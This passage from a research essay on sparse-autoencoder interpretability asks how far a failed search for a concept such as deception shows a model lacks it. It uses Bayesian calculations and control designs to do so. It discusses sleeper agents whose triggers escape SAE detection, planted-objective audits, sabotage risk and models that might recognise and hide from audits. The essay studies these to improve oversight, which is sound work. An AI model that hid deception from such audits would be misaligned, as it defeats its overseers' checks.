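| The dictionary reproduces activations closely | Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left out up to 35% of the variance |

The result for trained dictionaries is encouraging, but it supports only the claim that another run would give similar latents. Nelson and colleagues deliberately don't address whether the latents match the true features, since nobody can test that without knowing those features. Agreement between runs is necessary for a reliable match, but it isn't sufficient.

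The tests with planted features don't settle the question, because Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings best resembles real activations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They also note that its conclusion is so strong that someone could take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### Larger dictionaries may converge

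Peng and colleagues also offer the best reply to the evidence of instability. They prove that, under their assumptions and with a suitable L0, a dictionary that is too small still recovers some of the true features, starting with the most common ones. Larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones.

To explain why, they imagine someone building a vocabulary for the scenes of daily life. If a tree always stood by a sidewalk, the word "sidewalktree" would save space. But describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" become more useful as the scenes become more varied.

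They tested this theory's predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. When they trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, each pair shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions with the most variance, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

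The most surprising prediction was that a general latent lost to splitting should come back if the dictionary grows large enough. In tests on families of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level, from general to specific, was best in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Some general concepts became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again.

These results make it plausible that Leask and colleagues saw a middle stage of growth, or used the wrong L0. But embedding models aren't chat models, and about 30% of the small dictionaries' latents still lacked a match at some larger width. Even if the theory is right, it supports the uniqueness of a dictionary much more than its completeness. Dictionaries add common concepts first, as the frequency rule would suggest, so the concept of an AI deceiving its own user would be one of the last added. Nobody knows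 how long the full list is.

### Reading every entry

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million alive latents. Reading them all at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Language models would have to do most of the reading, and Olah worried about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. Dominance tended to be higher in sparser dictionaries, so lowering L0 to get shorter explanations may give these less interpretable latents a larger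 share of the activation.

At the other extreme, rare latents are hard to check. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, so it would probably not show whether a label such as "Greek philosophers" was wrong.

The latents that matter most for safety may hardly ever fire. Roger Grosse sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use, in which the developer would monitor "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if they activated more than a handful of times in use. Such features must therefore rarely fire on ordinary outputs. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find them, since automated labelling currently needs examples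 of a latent firing.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised enumerative safety as a goal. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël was more hopeful about listing features, because SAEs had worked surprisingly well, but still found it very unclear how to build a safety argument on them. For example, if a sleeper agent is trained to behave badly only when a certain trigger appears, an SAE trained on text without the trigger would not reveal the deception. Charbel-Raphaël conceded that this example might be a little unfair, since the sleeper agent's own training data does contain deceptive material.

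### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than giving up on SAEs. The auditors who uncovered Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden objective needed one informative latent, and it didn't matter to them whether it was atomic or whether another training run would have produced it.

This advice works for finding concepts, because a researcher can check a promising latent on new texts and discard it if it fails. It doesn't help much with ruling concepts out. A concept may have its own latent at one dictionary width, be split across several latents at another and be missing at a third, so the researcher's choice of width partly determines whether the concept appears on the list.

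## When is a failed search evidence that the model lacks the concept?

An empty search is like a negative medical test. How much it should change our view of whether the model has the concept depends on how often such searches miss concepts the model has, and on how likely the model was to have this one before the search. Bayes' rule combines the two.

### One failed search

Suppose a researcher is 90% sure before searching that the model represents a concept. The search has a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning it finds 60% of the concepts the model represents. That is about the share of London boroughs that had latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Suppose also that the search never reports a concept the model lacks. In 1,000 such searches, the model has the concept in 900, and 360 of those fail. It lacks the concept in the other 100, all of which fail. After one failed search, the probability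 that the model has the concept is therefore 360/460, or about 0.78.

For a prior probability p and a sensitivity s, the general formula is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If the sensitivity is 0.95, only 45 of the 900 searches miss, and the probability that the model has the concept after a failed search falls to 45/145, which is still about 0.31.

| Prior probability | After a failure, s = 0.6 | After a failure, s = 0.95 | After a failure, s = 0.99 |
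|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The bottom row is probably the right one for deception as a subject, since general training text includes many stories about liars. Even if a search missed only one concept in a hundred, its failure would not settle whether the model has this one. For a narrower concept, such as the model deceiving its own user, people disagree about the prior, so they will disagree by a similar margin about what to conclude from a failed search.

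*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that a search of thousands of latents turns up chance matches, so the assumption of no false finds is generous. Suppose the search reports a match for 60% of the 900 concepts the model has, but also for 30% of the 100 it lacks. It then fails for 360 of the concepts the model has and 70 of those it lacks, so after a failed search the probability that the model has the concept is 360/430, or 0.84. Some of the matches in the 60% are also due to chance, so the search is less sensitive than that figure suggests.

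### Searching several dictionaries

Repeating a weak search would strengthen the evidence if the searches were independent. If the model has the concept, five independent searches with a sensitivity of 0.6 would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Five failures would therefore lower the probability that the model has the concept from 0.9 to 0.08.

Searches of dictionaries trained on the same activations are not independent, because they tend to miss the same concepts. Suppose that, of the 360 misses, 315 are concepts that every dictionary of this kind would miss because they are too rare or too weak to get a latent. The other 45 were missed only because of the random starting weights. More dictionaries will soon recover the 45 but not the 315. After five failures, the probability that the model has the concept is 315/415, or 0.76, hardly lower than the 0.78 after one.

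These searches are similar even though two dictionaries can share less than a third of their latents. Some of that difference comes from short training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that the overlap rises with training time and falls as researchers add latents or let more of them fire. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found the same dependence on training. Its dictionaries of 16,384 latents shared about 20% of them between seeds after 200 million activations, and its dictionaries of 2,048 latents shared about 31% after 100 million.

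Two dictionaries can also represent the same subspace with different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the low-dimensional spaces they spanned did. One dictionary may have latents for lying to the police and cheating at cards, and another may divide the same region of activation space differently. Searching both helps if one has a latent close to the researcher's concept, but not if the concept lies outside the space that both cover.

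A researcher can measure how much a second search adds by testing both searches on concepts the model is known to have. Suppose each search misses 40 of 100 such concepts. If the searches were independent, they would miss about 16 of the same concepts. If they miss 35 of the same concepts, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.65, which is the value to use in the formula. A second search adds more if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, for instance because its SAE was trained on different text.

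### Why a measured sensitivity may not transfer

The formula needs the sensitivity for the concept in question, but researchers have measured it only for other concepts. The average over those concepts can also differ greatly from the sensitivity for the target. Suppose the search finds 95% of common boroughs and 25% of rare ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is 60%, but if the target resembles the rare boroughs, a failed search lowers the probability that the model has the concept only from 0.90 to 0.87.

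Deception also differs from boroughs and board squares in ways unrelated to frequency, since a lie often has no word that marks it and people disagree about which cases count. These differences can make deception harder to find, but passages about lying are probably more common than mentions of most boroughs, so a search for the broad subject might do better than 0.6. The borough figure could therefore be too high or too low for deception.

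Measuring sensitivity on deception itself would be the direct solution, but it requires undisputed examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of AI systems that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. They judge several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. If they are right, nobody can yet say what sensitivity to use in the formula for strategic deception.

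Scores for individual latents, such as the average sensitivity of around 0.9 that Tian and colleagues report, can't fill the gap because they don't cover concepts that have no latent. Scores for labels are even less suitable. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a unit, in a related kind of dictionary, that fires on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest". Its label had perfect scores on two automated tests, but the unit didn't fire on several of the same words in passages where it fired on others. Harder test cases might have exposed the problem.

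### The premises between the five claims

People draw five claims from an empty search, ranging from "this search returned nothing" to "the model cannot behave in this way". Each stronger claim needs a further premise.

If a search fails, we can conclude that the dictionary lacks a suitable latent only if the search would have recognised one. For a keyword search, the biggest threat to this assumption is bad labels. In the hand-checked sample from Gemma 3 27B, about half of the latents with a coherent meaning had an inaccurate label. A search that ranks every latent on labelled examples avoids this problem, but it can still give a low rank to a latent that fires on only some cases of the concept.

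Inferring from a failed search that the layer lacks a concept assumes that the SAE has a findable latent, or group of latents, for every concept in the activations. The clearest evidence against this assumption is the harmful-intent result from Smith and colleagues, in which a dense probe succeeded where their SAE latents did not. Peng and colleagues' position paper gives a general reason to expect this, which is that a classifier using the SAE's reconstruction has less information than one using the original activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

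Concluding from a failed search at one layer that the model lacks a concept assumes that the concept, if represented anywhere in the model, would be readable at the layer and tokens the researcher examined. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this assumption often fails because of "cross-layer superposition". Which layer computes something makes little difference to training, so a model may spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so it includes their contributions to the feature, but a feature that later layers help to build will be incomplete at the layer under study. Templeton and colleagues present this as a belief and do not measure how common it is.

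Concluding that a model cannot deceive because it lacks a representation of deception assumes that deceiving requires one. This assumption is challenged by the philosophical argument that a system can behave according to a rule without storing the rule anywhere. No experiment has settled how far this argument applies to language models, partly because researchers would first have to show that a model lacks the representation.

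The first three premises can be turned into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 probability that the model represents the concept. If it does, this layer carries the concept in a readable form with probability 0.8. If the layer does, the dictionary has a latent for it with probability 0.7, and if there is a latent, the search finds it with probability 0.9. The search can succeed only if all four conditions hold, and Bayes' rule gives the following results.

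| Statement | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some latent tracks the concept | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The layer carries the concept | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| The model represents the concept | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The same failure is almost conclusive evidence about what is in the dictionary, but it should barely change one's beliefs about the model. Although the researcher would notice 90% of suitable latents, the search's sensitivity for detecting the concept in the model is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5.

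Some researchers would not assign a number. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain themselves, proposes a deliberately lopsided rule. A positive result counts only if it passes a control, while a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because the tested route is never the only possible one. If several different methods fail their controls, researchers can draw a conclusion about the evidence but not about the model. This rule is right when nobody knows how sensitive the test is. But when researchers have measured its sensitivity on suitable concepts, refusing to update on a failure discards information.

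### A search whose failure would carry weight

The researcher first has to define the concept with labelled examples instead of a word. "Deception" is too loose, but "the assistant tells a user something that contradicts a fact in its own instructions" can be checked against the transcript. The contrasting examples should include honest mistakes, true statements in the same setting, and fiction that the user asked for. The researcher keeps some examples out of the search and uses them to test any match.

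A **positive control** is a concept that the researcher knows the model has. The controls should occur about as often as the target in the SAE's training text and be about as abstract. For the assistant example, they might include an assistant that changes a correct answer because the user objected, or one that hints at something it won't state. If the search finds cities and chemical elements but misses these controls, its failure to find the target is little evidence that the model lacks it. The researcher also needs a way to know that the model has each control. If they choose controls because a dense probe detects them, they can't use those controls to measure how often dense probes fail.

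With few controls, the estimate of sensitivity is also imprecise. Finding 19 of 20 controls gives an estimate of 0.95, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 0.75, which would make the probability in the first example 0.69 instead of 0.31. Showing that sensitivity is at least 0.95, at the usual 5% level, takes 59 controls with no misses.

**Negative controls.** The researcher also needs to know how often the search returns false positives. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common standard, which assigns a latent to a word if the latent fires before that word more than four times as often as expected by chance. The standard rejected all 16 candidates chosen to be meaningless, including random directions and nearly dead latents. With only 16 candidates, however, a false-positive rate of 17% could still produce this result.

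Rejecting meaningless candidates doesn't prove that the accepted ones mean what they seem to. The same study removed each accepted latent's contribution from the model's activations and checked whether this worsened predictions of the latent's word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the 405 latents the study could evaluate, and for 0.5% of matched controls. The other 55% may have been misinterpreted, or the removal test may have been too weak to detect their effect. Only positive controls for the removal test can show which explanation is right. Requiring a match to pass such a test will make more searches come up empty, so the positive controls have to pass it as well.

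**Groups, widths and seeds.** The search should fit k-sparse probes with up to a hundred or so latents, because the concept may be split among them. It should cover several dictionary widths, since a narrow dictionary may blend the concept with concepts that occur with it and a wide one may break it up. It should also cover several seeds, mainly to guard against the bad luck described above. All the searches together should count as one test with one measured sensitivity. Each additional dictionary makes a chance match more likely, which is another reason to hold back some examples.

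A dense probe on the activation x, pooled over the whole prompt, tests whether the layer contains the information. A second probe on the reconstruction error e tests whether the SAE discarded it. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries are best for this because they avoid shrinkage.

**Behaviour.** The researcher can also check whether the model does anything that requires the concept. For example, they can ask it to sort transcripts into deceptive ones and honest mistakes, or put it in situations where misleading the user would benefit it. If the model reliably sorts the transcripts correctly or misleads the user, it is using relevant information that the search missed. If it does neither, that is only modest evidence that the concept is absent, because the model may have a concept that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

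If the search succeeds on the positive controls, its results on the target have fairly clear readings.

| Latents | Probe on x | Probe on e | Behaviour | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either | The dictionary left out at least part of the concept |
| Fail | Succeeds | Fails | Either | The concept is in the reconstruction, but spread over too many latents |
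| Fail | Fails | Fails | Present | The concept is at another layer, or not linearly readable, or the examples are wrong |
| Fail | Fails | Fails | Absent | The layer probably lacks a linearly readable form of the concept |

Only the last row is evidence that the model lacks the concept. It supports a conclusion such as "On texts of the kind tested, at this layer, neither a linear probe nor any group of up to 100 latents in the dictionaries examined detected the concept, using a procedure that detected 57 of 60 comparable concepts." *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that negative results are most informative when researchers state the search procedure and metrics precisely, as this example does.

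With the earlier invented numbers and a sensitivity of 0.95 for concepts the layer carries, a failed search would lower the probability that the layer carries the concept from 0.72 to 0.11. The probability that the model represents the concept would fall only from 0.90 to 0.68, because even if the model represents it, there is a 20% chance that it isn't readable at this layer. If the whole procedure also failed at other layers, the probability that the model represents it would fall further. No published search for deception seems to have included every part of this procedure.

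### How much weight researchers give to absence

Peng and colleagues think that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at working with known ones. In one of their examples, researchers looked for properties of news headlines that predict clicks. They trained an SAE on the headlines, picked latents that predicted clicks, and turned each into a description such as "protests or actions of dissent". They could then label the headlines for each property directly and test whether it predicted clicks. This test would catch errors caused by an unreliable latent.

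Peng and colleagues don't discuss claims that a model lacks a concept, but their argument weakens such claims when they rest on failed SAE searches. A search for deception starts from a known concept, which is where they find SAEs weakest, and an empty search produces no candidate that a later check could correct. They leave open the possibility that better methods could make SAEs competitive on known concepts too.

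Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has and didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all. But they saw a reason for optimism in their latent for security flaws, which responded both to discussions of such flaws and to flawed code. If that pattern is general, an SAE trained on abstract discussions of a danger might also detect concrete cases that its training text lacked. This would help most with dangers like an AI system deceiving its user, which people write about much more often than they document.

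They also suggested a different kind of absence claim, that a known latent stays inactive, for example when someone asks Claude for help with weapons. This kind of claim is easier to calibrate because researchers can test the latent on cases where it should fire.

Lamsiyah and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey, treat a failed search mainly as a problem to diagnose, and recommend testing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. This is good advice for someone trying to find the concept, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model, because there may always be another cause to test.

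In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda calls it incredibly hard to prove rigorously that a model has no deception circuits, and asks whether doing so would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He doesn't think testing only a model's inputs and outputs would be reliable enough either, at least for systems much smarter than people. He wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, and allows that automated researchers might change these conclusions.

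One reply to the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Any deception circuit in the rest would never operate, so they would not have to prove it was absent. Another reply objected that, as far as its writer knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model that it covered. A third warned that removing the reconstruction error would not be enough, because SAE reconstructions might carry hidden information in the exact strengths of the latents, or in latents that don't quite mean what people think.

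Nanda's Google DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, after the harmful-intent results. At the end of that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's move away from complete understanding and towards methods it could test on current models.

Absence claims are best defended with a measured error rate, since proof is out of reach. Doctors likewise rely on negative tests without examining every cell. To measure an audit's error rate, researchers can plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it. Anthropic's hidden-objective audit was a first attempt, and all three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, so many more planted problems would be needed. Anthropic has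 since begun a preliminary investigation of whether its audits would reveal a new model deliberately trying to sabotage the company's work.

Testing an audit on planted problems assumes that a real problem would be no better hidden. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 makes a version of this assumption explicit. The company stated that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model's ability to deceive was great enough to invalidate the evidence. If a model could recognise an audit and hide from it, a sensitivity measured on less capable models would be too high, and the calculation would overstate how reassuring it is to find nothing.
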